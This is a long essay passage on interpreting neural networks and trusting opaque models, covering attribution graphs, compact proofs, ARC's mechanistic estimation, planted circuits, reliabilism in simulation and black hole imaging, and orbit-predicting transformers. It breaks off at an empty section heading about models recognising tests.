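In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. In their graph of the model's computation, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The features for Dallas also promoted "Austin" directly, without going through Texas.

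When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened but those for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it stopped naming capitals. Finally, they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

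Swapping the Texas features for California ones provides the best evidence, because a memorised sentence about Dallas would not explain why the model then mentions Sacramento. The changes in other features are weaker evidence, since the intervention itself guarantees some of them. Someone who has seen the result can also predict, without a computer, what should happen if they swap in another state's features. The weights alone would not have helped them make that prediction, though it applies only to this one prompt.

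Another case shows the limits of such an explanation. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates the total, while another works out from the 6 and the 9 that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. The two groups are clearly real, but there must be more to the mechanism.

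Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Much of what is missing is an explanation of attention, since the graphs show what information the model moved from one token to another but not why.

A replacement model may also be easier to read because it works differently from the original. When a prompt paired Zagreb with Croatia and then gave Copenhagen, Copenhagen features in one type of replacement activated more Copenhagen features in a chain of seven steps. The type that Anthropic preferred put all these features in the first layer. This makes the diagram simpler, but if the original model builds up the signal in stages, the diagram omits them.

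### Simpler networks and better descriptions

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had doubts about sparse features at the time of Anthropic's papers. In March 2025 it reported using them to detect harmful requests to a language model and comparing them with a probe, a simple weighted sum of the model's raw activations. The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of request missing from its training data. Detectors built from sparse features did worse on those new kinds, and the team decided to give such features lower priority. The result suggests that the features leave out something useful. But a probe only shows that the information is present, and like the tide program, it can be accurate without explaining anything.

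If a finished network is too tangled to read, researchers can try to train one that isn't. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described small language models they had trained with nearly all weights held at zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For a simple task, such as closing a quotation in code with the same kind of mark that opened it, they removed every part of the model the task did not need.

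The remaining part of the network was small enough to follow. One part detects quotation marks, and another tells single marks from double ones. An attention step then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the quotation, where the model produces the matching closing mark. A person can remember this mechanism and use it to predict what the model will do.

These networks are the counterpart of the cloudless planets that climate scientists study, and they raise the same doubt, because an ordinary model may close its quotations in some other way. They also need far more computing than an ordinary model of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had not found a way to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. But researchers now know one way a transformer can close a quotation, and knowing what to look for makes the search in an ordinary model much easier.

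A month earlier, researchers at Anthropic had explained in unusual detail how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text wrapped at a fixed width, where a new line starts if the next word won't fit. Haiku can break the lines correctly, although it receives tokens instead of individual characters and isn't told the width. The researchers found that it keeps a running count of the characters in the line, represented as a position along a curve in the space of possible activations. Attention layers compare this position with the width of earlier lines to work out how much room is left, and the model starts a new line if the next word is longer than that.

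When the researchers changed the count inside the model, its line breaks changed. They also found strings of characters that disrupted the count and made the model break lines in the wrong place. An explanation that helps people find new mistakes in a model's output has passed a harder test than one that fits only the correct answers.

Each sparse feature was active over some range of character counts, so together the features cut the curve into overlapping pieces. A complete list of them would have been accurate, but somebody still had to notice the curve, which was the simple idea.

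### Explaining the training instead

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that most of what a network has learned can be described briefly. Three rules are enough to make someone unbeatable at noughts and crosses, although the game has 255,168 possible sequences of play. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go, despite centuries of instruction books. Much of what people know about the world also consists of separate facts that no formula can generate. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and there is a famous song about red ones. A network that recognises balloons and thousands of other things must store such details, so any description of it that works will be long.

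Lillicrap and Kording propose that, instead of the weights, researchers explain three things that take less space to describe: the architecture, which is how the layers connect; the objective, which defines what counts as an error; and the learning rule, which adjusts the weights to reduce that error. All three fit on a few pages, and people who understand them can build new networks for new tasks. Lillicrap and Kording think neuroscientists should likewise ask how the brain learns to work before asking how it works.

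The proposal leaves out the training data. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) points out that these data are "undeniably non-compact", and asks whether scientists will have to include all of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, in their description of how vision works. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge this, but hope to understand how learning turns data into a network without having to understand the data.

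In effect, Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, reply that people do not understand that process either. The usual learning rule looks simple enough:

- new w = w − ε × (slope of the error as w changes)

Here w is a weight and ε sets the size of the step. But the slope for each weight depends on all the other weights, which are changing too. Suppose a network has only two weights, a and b, and is trained to make its output, a × b, equal 6. With the squared error, the slope for a is 2b(ab − 6), so how far a moves depends on b, and vice versa. If both weights start at 0, both slopes are 0 and the network never learns. If both start at 0.01 and ε is 0.05, the output reaches 5.95 after 13 steps, and the weights settle at about 2.45 each. If they start at 1 and 2, the output is again 6, even though the weights settle at different values,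 about 2.21 and 2.71.

Stein and Raidl identify this feedback as one of three properties that make training a complex system. Another is sensitivity to the starting weights. They cite an experiment in which a network trained successfully with one method of choosing random starting weights but failed with another that differed in a single setting. In another experiment, the choice of method changed the error rate on new examples by up to 12 percentage points. This is weaker than the sensitivity Lorenz found, because the researchers changed the method rather than making small changes to the weights themselves. Stein and Raidl accept that their claim depends on what counts as a small change.

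They also point to the training data. Networks that learned to recognise shapes did better or worse depending on whether they saw squares, circles and equilateral triangles before more varied shapes. In another case, researchers changed one training image so slightly that people could not see the difference, and the trained network reversed its answers on 16 of 30 test images.

Researchers have the code, the data and every value each weight takes during training, yet they often can't predict even roughly what a change will do until they have trained the network. By de Regt's test, they do not understand training. Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because removing the properties that cause it would change how networks learn.

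These examples show that a short recipe is not enough for understanding. But Lorenz also had to run his three equations, and he still found a simple account of much of what they did. Some patterns in neural network training are already predictable. For example, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final average error from training runs that used far less computing.

However, a network's average error reveals little about what it has learned. Two hospitals could use the same code to train networks on their own scans and get the same error rate, even if one network relies on tumours and the other on a mark left by the scanner. Because the code is the same, somebody would have to examine the two networks, or test them on scans without the mark, to tell them apart.

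## How can an explanation of a network be told apart from a copy of it?

Anyone who explains how the two hospitals' networks work needs a way to judge each explanation. Faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the network computes, is not enough on its own, because an exact copy of the network on another computer would match it on every scan without explaining anything. Researchers therefore have to weigh an explanation's faithfulness against its size.

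### How a replacement model turns into a copy

Researchers can make a replacement model match the original network more closely by adding features. Each feature can then respond to something narrower, but people have more features to label.

A small network that reads four whole numbers, each from 0 to 63, has 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. A replacement model with one feature for every input, each producing the network's answer to that input, would match the network perfectly. It would also score very well on the usual complexity penalty, because only one feature would be active at a time, but it would just be a table of answers. A low count of active features therefore does not prove that a replacement model explains anything, and the total number of features matters too.

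Researchers add corrections called error terms to a replacement model so that its output matches the real one exactly, but these can hide how little the model's features explain. If a layer's real output is 10 and the features supply 7, the error term is 3. If the features supplied only 1, an error term of 9 would make the match just as exact. Nobody can label an error term, because it is only what the features left out. A fairer measure of the features is how well the replacement model does without error terms.

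There is no agreed rule for how many extra features a slightly better match to the network justifies. One way to decide is to ask what the explanation lets you avoid doing.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied this idea to the task of picking the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer and no MLP layers. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs.

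You can prove a network's accuracy by running it on all 16,777,216 inputs and counting the correct answers. This takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations but no insight into how the network works. You can also prove, without any computation, that the accuracy is at least 0 per cent. Gross and colleagues wanted proofs in between, short enough to need little computation but strong enough to guarantee a high accuracy, and they had to know how the network worked to write one.

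They found that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size. Increasing the number by 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4. The network then copies the numbers it attends to, in proportion to the attention. Given 12, 40, 7 and 41, it puts about 77 per cent of its attention on 41, nearly all the rest on 40, and answers 41.

Because the network averages what it copies, many inputs don't need checking. Suppose the largest number is 50 and the last is 7. If the network outputs 50 when both remaining places hold 30, and also when both hold 12, it must output 50 when they hold one of each. So only inputs with at most three different numbers need checking. There are at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations of three numbers, and the researchers assumed the worst order. This proof needs about four million times less computing than running every input, and it guarantees at least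 95.3 per cent accuracy.

Still shorter proofs do not check every combination of three numbers. They group together all the numbers well below the largest, since these get little attention, and assume the input contains whichever of them are worst for the network.

The researchers also measured how much each proof leaves unexplained. They counted the numbers someone would still have to fill in by observation to describe the network's behaviour fully, if the proof's assumptions about its structure are correct. Running every input explains nothing, so the count is one score for each of 64 possible answers to each of 16,777,216 inputs, or about 1.1 billion. These are the results for four of the proofs, with costs and counts rounded to powers of 2:

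| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Group the smaller numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also approximate attention by size alone | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

The network is right 99.9 per cent of the time even when its guaranteed accuracy is only 70.2 per cent. The guarantee is lower because the explanation is incomplete. Wherever the researchers did not know what a small part of the network did, they had to assume that it reduced accuracy as much as possible.

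Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof. The shorter ones gave weaker guarantees and tended to leave fewer numbers unexplained, so they seemed to need more understanding. The relation between length and understanding is loose, since the proof in the last row of the table explains more than the one above it but is longer.

The researchers also compared proofs of the same length. Some of these rely on the approximation that attention depends on size alone, which is more accurate for some of the 151 networks than for others. The guarantee tended to be stronger where the approximation was more accurate. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, the approximation's accuracy accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in the guarantee's strength. This is moderate evidence that the guarantee reflects how faithful an explanation is, in one very simple kind of network. The researchers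 say the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

The main obstacle they found was small errors with no known pattern. Suppose a hundred parts of a network each add an error of +1 or −1. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 10 in size. But anyone who wants a proof without knowing the signs has to allow for 100. When the researchers simplified each of the four tables of weights behind the attention scores separately, the worst case they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, the problem would be worse in networks with many layers, and they suggest settling for arguments about what typically happens.

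### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which helped fund the compact proofs, has taken that approach. It tests whether an explanation helps estimate a network's average behaviour at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs, using the same amount of computation.

Random sampling is hard to beat for estimating a network's accuracy. For a network that is right 95 per cent of the time, 10,000 random inputs typically give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, regardless of the network's internal structure. But sampling does not explain the answer, and it is useless for very rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a disaster that happens only if three conditions hold at once. If each condition has a one-in-a-million chance, someone who knows from the network's structure that they are independent can estimate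 each chance from about a million samples and multiply the three to get 1 in 10^18. Without that knowledge, they would need about 10^18 samples.

ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it follows from the network's structure and never assumes that unseen inputs behave like those already seen. The term has no formal definition. Suppose, for example, that a method starts from a structural argument that a network's average output is 0, then runs 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an average of about 1. A mechanistic method can use the new results only for those 100 inputs, and must keep its estimate of 0 for the rest until there is a structural reason to change it.

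An explanation could pass a test on the network's average output by simply stating that average. ARC therefore requires the method to answer questions chosen at random from a large family, such as what the average output is when part of the input is fixed and the rest varies. It also limits the explanation to roughly the length of the network's list of weights.

A copy of the network offers no advantage in this test, because you can only run it, which is sampling again. But ARC does not require that people can understand the explanation, which "may be as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net", so an algorithm could pass even if nobody understood the network. In that respect, ARC's test is less demanding than de Regt's, which requires that scientists can see the consequences for themselves.

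### Results on random networks

So far, ARC has had the most success with networks whose weights are random. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of one such network over random inputs without running it.

Some averages in a network can be calculated without running it. Suppose a neuron's total input follows a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron turns negative totals into zero. Its average activation is then exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. If a neuron in the next layer has weights 2 and −1 on two such neurons, its average total input is 2 × 0.399 − 0.399, or about 0.399. Estimating the first average from 10,000 samples would take far more work and be accurate only to within about 0.006.

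In later layers the totals no longer follow a bell curve exactly, so Wu and colleagues also track how neurons vary together in pairs, threes and fours. They do this with statistics called cumulants, calculating each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. In wide networks, tracking groups of up to K neurons makes the mean squared error fall in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the number of neurons in a layer. With K = 3, doubling the width cuts the error to an eighth.

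The tests used networks 256 neurons wide, with about 17 billion samples run on each to find the right answer. With two hidden layers, the best alternatives to sampling had about a thousandth of its error for the same amount of computation. With four layers, they were 10 to 100 times better than sampling. With eight, they did worse than sampling when they tracked groups of four.

Wu and colleagues' estimates were particularly accurate for rare events. With a budget equivalent to 5,695 samples, guessing zero is more accurate than sampling for anything rarer than about 1 in 5,700. For events a hundred times rarer, their typical error was under 30 per cent.

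In June 2026 ARC and the competition company AIcrowd announced a contest to improve on these methods. Contestants could also use sampling, though ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid it. Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, or 2.1 million weights. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling. One team reports in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* that its refined form of sampling scored 23 times better than its estimate from the weights.

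For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons and 16.8 million weights, to give methods like Wu and colleagues' a better chance. This looks a little like changing the test to suit a preferred method, but the organisers were open about it, and 16 layers is still twice the depth at which the published method had problems. Submissions close on 17 October 2026.

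A random network doesn't do anything useful, so there is little in it to explain. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to part of the base case of a proof by induction. The harder step is to keep the estimate accurate as training changes the weights.

### Results on trained networks

ARC has made much less progress on trained networks. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. The ones ARC has studied longest take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

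The smallest of these networks reads two numbers and has 10 weights. ARC's analysis lets you build a tidier version that is never wrong and in which every weight is 1 or −1. After it reads both numbers, one neuron holds the second minus the first, and the other holds the first minus the second, with any negative result replaced by zero. Given 3 and then 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, which indicates that the first number is smaller.

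In the trained network, two quantities that should be equal differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes only when its two input numbers are almost the same. On a plane of all input pairs, these cases fill a sliver with a total angle of 1/2,048 radians, out of 2π for the full circle. That predicts one error in about 13,000, very close to the measured rate. ARC needed a handful of operations for this estimate, compared with tens of thousands of samples to estimate the rate by sampling.

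ARC also has a stricter test, introduced in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. Every check whose result you could not have foreseen adds to a total measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a coin toss. The total also includes any surprise left in the network's accuracy. ARC considers the network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits that training needed to select it. Checking the signs and sizes of the 10 weights added 14 bits, comparing pairs of quantities added 4, and finding two near-equalities to 1 part in 2,048 added 11 each. The total of 40 is plausibly about what training needed, whereas storing 10 weights in a 32-bit format takes 320 bits. This is close to a numerical test for telling an explanation from a copy, though someone still has to estimate how many bits training used.

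The next network has 32 weights, reads three numbers and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC roughly matched sampling on it and thinks it more or less understands the network. The one after that has 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do. One, for example, tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the latest. But most of the others have many strong connections, and small errors in the approximations added up. ARC could not use what it knew to estimate the accuracy well, and says matching sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough.

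A network with 432 weights is tiny compared with a language model with hundreds of billions. In a 2026 overview, a researcher at ARC admits that there isn't "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", where "this type" means problems in which the network has special structure. But the test is demanding, and people who fail it may still know something about a network.

### Predicting new edits

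Another way to test an explanation is to change the network in a way nobody tried while developing it, and check whether the explanation correctly predicts the result. The explanation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 was slightly off in this kind of test. It implied that the model would answer 92 after one edit, but the model answered 91.

The networks that pick the largest of four numbers allow a sharper prediction. If someone reverses the sign of the attention scores, the smallest number should get the most attention, so the network should start picking the smallest. It should also make more mistakes, because Gross and colleagues found that the copying step is unreliable for numbers below about 7. This rarely affects the search for the largest number, since all four numbers are that small in fewer than one input in 5,000. But the smallest is below 7 in more than a third of inputs.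 If the edited network failed mainly on those inputs, that would be good evidence for the explanation, because few other explanations would predict it.

A table of answers fails this kind of test because it contains no attention scores to reverse, but an exact copy passes because you can make the same edit to the copy and run it. So the test separates explanations from copies only if people must predict the result without running anything.

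### Circuits with known answers

Jonas and Kording tried neuroscience methods on a chip that engineers already understood. Interpretability researchers can run a similar test by planting a circuit in a neural network and checking whether a method finds it.

Nobody knows the true circuits in ordinary language models, so researchers often compare a new method's results with circuits that other people worked out by hand, for tasks such as completing a sentence with the right person's name. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) does this too, but calls such circuits an "imperfect reference standard". If a method's result differs from one of these circuits, the mistake may be in the circuit worked out by hand.

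A program called Tracr avoids this by translating a short piece of code directly into the weights of a transformer. The resulting networks certainly contain the intended algorithm, but their weights look nothing like those of a trained network, so a method that does well on them might fail on a real one. *InterpBench* (2024) is a set of networks trained to follow a known circuit, with weights and activations similar to those of naturally trained networks.

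The scoring must not reward a method for returning a copy of the network. Suppose a network has 1,000 connections and the planted circuit uses 10 of them. A method that returns all 1,000 includes the whole circuit and reproduces the network's behaviour exactly, but 99 per cent of those connections are irrelevant. A method that returns 12 connections, 9 of them correct, misses one connection in the circuit but is far more useful.

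*CircuitKIT* (2026) puts thirteen methods of finding circuits in one program, so that researchers can compare them on the same tasks, with six diagnostics and matched baselines. Baselines help because a large enough circuit of randomly chosen parts may reproduce much of a network's behaviour.

Planted circuits are good for exposing bad methods. Success on them is weaker evidence that a method will work on a large model, because people can plant only algorithms they have already thought of. A language model may use other algorithms, or do a task in several overlapping ways.

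### What if there is no short explanation?

All these tests favour small explanations, but some behaviour may not have one. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that most of what a large network has learned can be summarised, since much of it consists of separate facts. Wolfram's irreducible computations raise a similar doubt about processes that follow simple rules.

A trained network could also be hard to read for reasons unrelated to what it does. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could, in any realistic amount of time, learn more from its code than from its outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, inspecting them would not help. This is a worst case, since ordinary training doesn't scramble weights on purpose. ARC proposes getting around it by watching the training and recording each piece of structure as it forms.

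In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, distinguishes two claims. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always eventually explained surprising results. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, and he puts the chance of this at less than 50%. Even if both claims are true, the explanations may be enormous, so this doesn't answer Lillicrap and Kording's doubt about short explanations.

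ARC also accepts that part of a network's behaviour may have no reason behind it. A program might read 100 binary digits but use only the first ten, and happen to output 1 for 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. An explanation can show that the other 90 digits don't matter, but nobody can explain the 49 per cent, because it is an accident. The only way to find it is to check all 1,024 combinations. The explanation is still worth having, even though it leaves some computation to do, because it cuts the number of cases to check from 2^100 to 1,024.

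Whether a partial account is good enough depends on what you want it for. You don't need a tight guarantee of the networks' accuracy to find out whether the order of the four numbers matters to them. Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on order, and the accuracy hardly changed. A partial account is much less help in showing that a network never does something, because an exception may be in the part nobody has explained.

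Researchers understood only a few of the neurons in ARC's network with 432 weights. Understanding those neurons gave them the idea for a network of their own, which has 22 hidden neurons and is right 99 per cent of the time, more often than the original. But they still can't explain why the original is right 95.3 per cent of the time rather than 90.

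## Can a simulation or a model that nobody understands be trusted?

Anyone can check how often ARC's network with 432 weights is right by giving it lists of numbers and counting the correct answers, even though nobody can fully explain it. Someone who didn't mind about one error in every twenty lists could reasonably use it. People rely on many things they don't understand. They took aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain.

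### Reliability instead of understanding

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek propose computational reliabilism, the view that a researcher has good reason to believe a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process. A process is reliable if it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They adapted this from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared a reliable process to a reliable espresso machine. A bad machine may make one good cup by luck, but if a good cup came from a reliable machine, the next will probably be good too.

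Under this definition, a researcher can trust a simulation or model without understanding its computation or being able to explain its output. A harbour master who has seen the tide program's forecasts match the water level for ten years has good reason to believe tomorrow's forecast, even without knowing what causes tides.

Somebody still has to show that the simulation is reliable. Durán and Formanek list four kinds of evidence:

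- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements
- robustness, which means that different models agree on the result
- the past successes and failures of the methods used to build the simulation
- expert judgement about the assumptions and about which results are plausible

Some researchers consider expert judgement alone a weak reason to trust a simulation, because experts can be idiosyncratic. Verification and validation are stronger reasons because they depend on mathematics and measurement.

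Two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy provide an example of robustness. One represented people individually, with realistic networks of contacts. The other divided the population into areas and assumed that people within each area mixed evenly. The epidemic peaked at nearly the same time in both, but it was 5 to 10 per cent larger in the second. The timing is therefore more believable than the size, because it depended less on how the modellers represented people's contacts.

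The evidence for a simulation's reliability must also be reliable. If a faulty random-number generator chooses the starting positions in Schelling's model of segregation, nobody should trust the results, however good the rest of the program is. So researchers need reasons to trust the generator, and then reasons to trust whatever test they used on it. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain ends. But a thermometer has the same problem, since somebody has to check it against another instrument.

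### Why a high score is not enough

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the view to machine learning. He now groups the evidence under three headings: how well the algorithm performs technically, how it fits into scientific practice, and whether the relevant communities accept it.

One of Durán's examples shows why technical performance is not enough to justify trusting a model. In 2016 two computer scientists trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photos to classify people as criminals or non-criminals, and reported an accuracy of about 95 per cent. When they shuffled the labels at random and retrained the network, the accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of photos. Yet Durán argues that the scientists had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal from facial features alone. A network can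 separate two sets of photos by anything that differs between them, just as a hospital's network may rely on a mark left by the scanner.

Durán is surely right about the classifier, but you can reject it without knowing how it works only if you know something about faces and crime. So even under computational reliabilism, people need to understand the subject well enough to tell whether a high score measures what they care about.

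### Trusting a picture of a black hole

Black hole imaging is a difficult case because nobody can visit a black hole to check the results. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to get roughly the resolution of a single telescope as wide as the Earth. But with so few telescopes, the data are full of gaps, and many very different images fit them. Imaging programs fill the gaps with assumptions, for example that the image is fairly smooth.

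In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) examine why anyone should believe pictures of black holes. Event Horizon Telescope researchers published an image of M87\*, the black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87, in 2019, and one of Sagittarius A\*, at the centre of our own galaxy, in 2022. Each time they used several imaging programs with many different settings, and the results strongly favoured a ring. The positions of bright spots on the ring varied with the program and settings, so the researchers do not trust those positions.

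As with climate models, this kind of agreement is good evidence only if the methods are independent. Suppose each of three methods has a one-in-ten chance of producing a false ring. If they are independent, all three will do so only one time in a thousand, but if they share the assumption that produces the ring, they could all be wrong one time in ten.

To learn about the black hole itself, such as how it spins, researchers compare the data with simulations of the hot, magnetised gas around it. They tested simulations of Sagittarius A\* against eleven facts drawn from observations, including its size and how much its brightness varies. None of their standard simulations matched all eleven, though two matched the nine that did not concern variability. Six simulations with less standard assumptions seemed to match everything, but each failed at least one test in longer runs.

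The researchers could not tell why the simulations failed. Some of the physics might be missing, or one of the eleven facts might be wrong. They might have applied one of the facts incorrectly, or the calculation might not be accurate enough. Since they couldn't trace the failures to particular assumptions, they didn't know what to change. Doboszewski and Elder consider this a worrying kind of opacity. It limits what anyone can learn about the black hole from the picture of the ring, though it doesn't undermine the picture itself, because the imaging programs didn't use these simulations.

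For M87\*, a clear group of simulations matches the observations, so the same opacity is much less of a problem. Opacity seems to matter most when a model fails. People can rely on evidence that a model works, but to repair one that fails, they usually need to know why it went wrong.

Astronomers would also like to use machine learning, because they collect data faster than they can analyse them. The image from the telescope's 2018 observations of M87\* did not appear until 2024. Doboszewski and Elder would accept a method that nobody can explain if researchers train it on varied data, keep track of its possible biases, and first test it where they already have other evidence. Where they have no such evidence, its results should also agree with those of independent methods.

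Volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails in archived pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope, and researchers used these to train a classifier. The classifier then found 2,487 more possible trails, and scientists confirmed 1,701 of them. Nobody knew how the classifier selected candidates, but this didn't matter because an expert could look at each picture.

PRIMO, a machine-learning method for black hole images, is harder to check. Its makers trained it on 30,720 snapshots from simulations, and it produced an image of M87\* about twice as sharp as the original. But the extra detail is finer than the telescope can resolve, so no other method can confirm it with the same data. PRIMO's training also relied on an estimate of the black hole's mass that came partly from the 2019 results, so its agreement with the original image is not fully independent evidence. Doboszewski and Elder would not draw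 conclusions from the extra detail, though they think it may be useful as a prediction to test with better telescopes.

### Outside the tested range

A smoke alarm with a dead battery has a perfect record if there has never been a fire. Whether that record makes it reliable depends on what reliability means. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes Durán's view as frequentist, which would make reliability a matter of how often a process gets things right. Durán prefers to define it as a propensity to give correct results over an appropriate range of cases, whether or not those cases have come up. This definition is better, but it makes reliability harder to establish, because the record covers only the cases that have come up.

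Software's track record can mislead when conditions change, as the first Ariane 5 launch showed in 1996. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket went off course and destroyed itself. Its guidance software had tried to store the rocket's horizontal speed in a format that can't hold numbers above 32,767. The same software had worked on the earlier Ariane 4, which flew a different path and never reached such a high value. The software wasn't opaque like a neural network, since the engineers could read every line. But anyone who remembered why it had worked on Ariane 4 would have known what to check before reusing it.

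Humphreys raised a related objection to reliabilism, that a single error can be serious enough to destroy trust in an algorithm even if such errors are extremely rare. For example, a face-recognition program might identify thousands of suspects correctly and then place an innocent person at the scene of a murder. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that such errors occur when one of the reliability checks is missing, inadequate or incorrect. Formal verification would have found the fault in Ariane 5's software, for instance. This is a fair explanation of a past accident, but it is less useful to someone who has to decide beforehand whether a check is missing.

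Machine learning can fail in the same way. Doboszewski and Elder describe a network that researchers trained on galaxies from simulated universes. It could estimate the density of matter in a whole universe to within about 10 per cent from a single galaxy. But networks trained on galaxies from either of two families of simulations failed on galaxies from the other. Since real galaxies come from neither family, a network's accuracy on one of them is little reason to trust its estimate for our own universe.

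Climate projections also go beyond the tested range, because nobody has measured the climate of 2100. Durán and Formanek say that climate scientists rely more on expert judgement than on validation because they have so little data. This understates the support for the projections, which also rest on known physics. Scientists have measured in laboratories how carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation, and it will do so in the same way in 2100. In 1967 a simple model by Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald predicted that more carbon dioxide would warm the lower atmosphere but cool the stratosphere above it. Measurements later showed both changes.

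In a climate missing from its training data, a learned weather model lacks the support that physical laws give a physics-based model. But physics-based models also depend partly on the present climate, because modellers tune their cloud formulas to it. That is a reason to be more confident that carbon dioxide will cause warming than about exactly how much.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

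In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The law also applies to falling apples and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network that could predict orbits had learned this law.

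They simulated planets moving around stars and trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of their positions. The network then predicted positions in new solar systems extremely well, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how closely predictions match the true values, and 1 is perfect.)

Next they trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. They gave it 1 per cent of the forces in our solar system and tested it on the rest. If it had learned something like Newton's law, these examples should have been enough, but its predictions were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. They repeated the search on five different samples and got five different formulas. None resembled Newton's, and three did not include distance.

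Vafa and colleagues also ran the search on a model they had given the true masses, positions and velocities. This time the search found Newton's law in every sample, so it could find the law. They conclude that the network relied on separate rules of thumb that did not carry over to new tasks.

A similar experiment with the board game Othello suggests how a network can predict well without representing everything that produced its data. The researchers took networks trained to predict moves and trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but it frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The networks had kept enough information to predict moves but had lost some of the other information about the board.

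Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the orbit network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other, and learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks ordinary coordinates and added noise during training so that the networks learned to cope with small errors.

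They then varied how many past positions a network could use. When it could use only two, they could read the gravitational force from its activations almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. When it could use 100, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but they could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly. The network seemed to rely more on forces, as Newton did, when it had few past positions, and more on the shape of the orbit, as Kepler did, when it had many.

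The Keplerian network made better predictions, so anyone choosing between the two on accuracy would have picked the one less like Newton. That choice would work as long as the planets kept to their ellipses. But if a star suddenly lost half its mass, Newton's law says that a planet on a circular orbit would escape. A network that just continued the old orbit would still predict the planet's return.

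Liu and colleagues suspect that a network with Newton's mechanism would work better in unfamiliar situations, but they call this speculation. All their training orbits had the same central mass, so their network could not learn how the force depends on mass. They also found the force by looking for it, which requires already knowing the law. Still, the two studies together show that excellent predictions reveal little about which mechanism a network uses, and that the network's design can change the mechanism.

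### When a model can recognise a test

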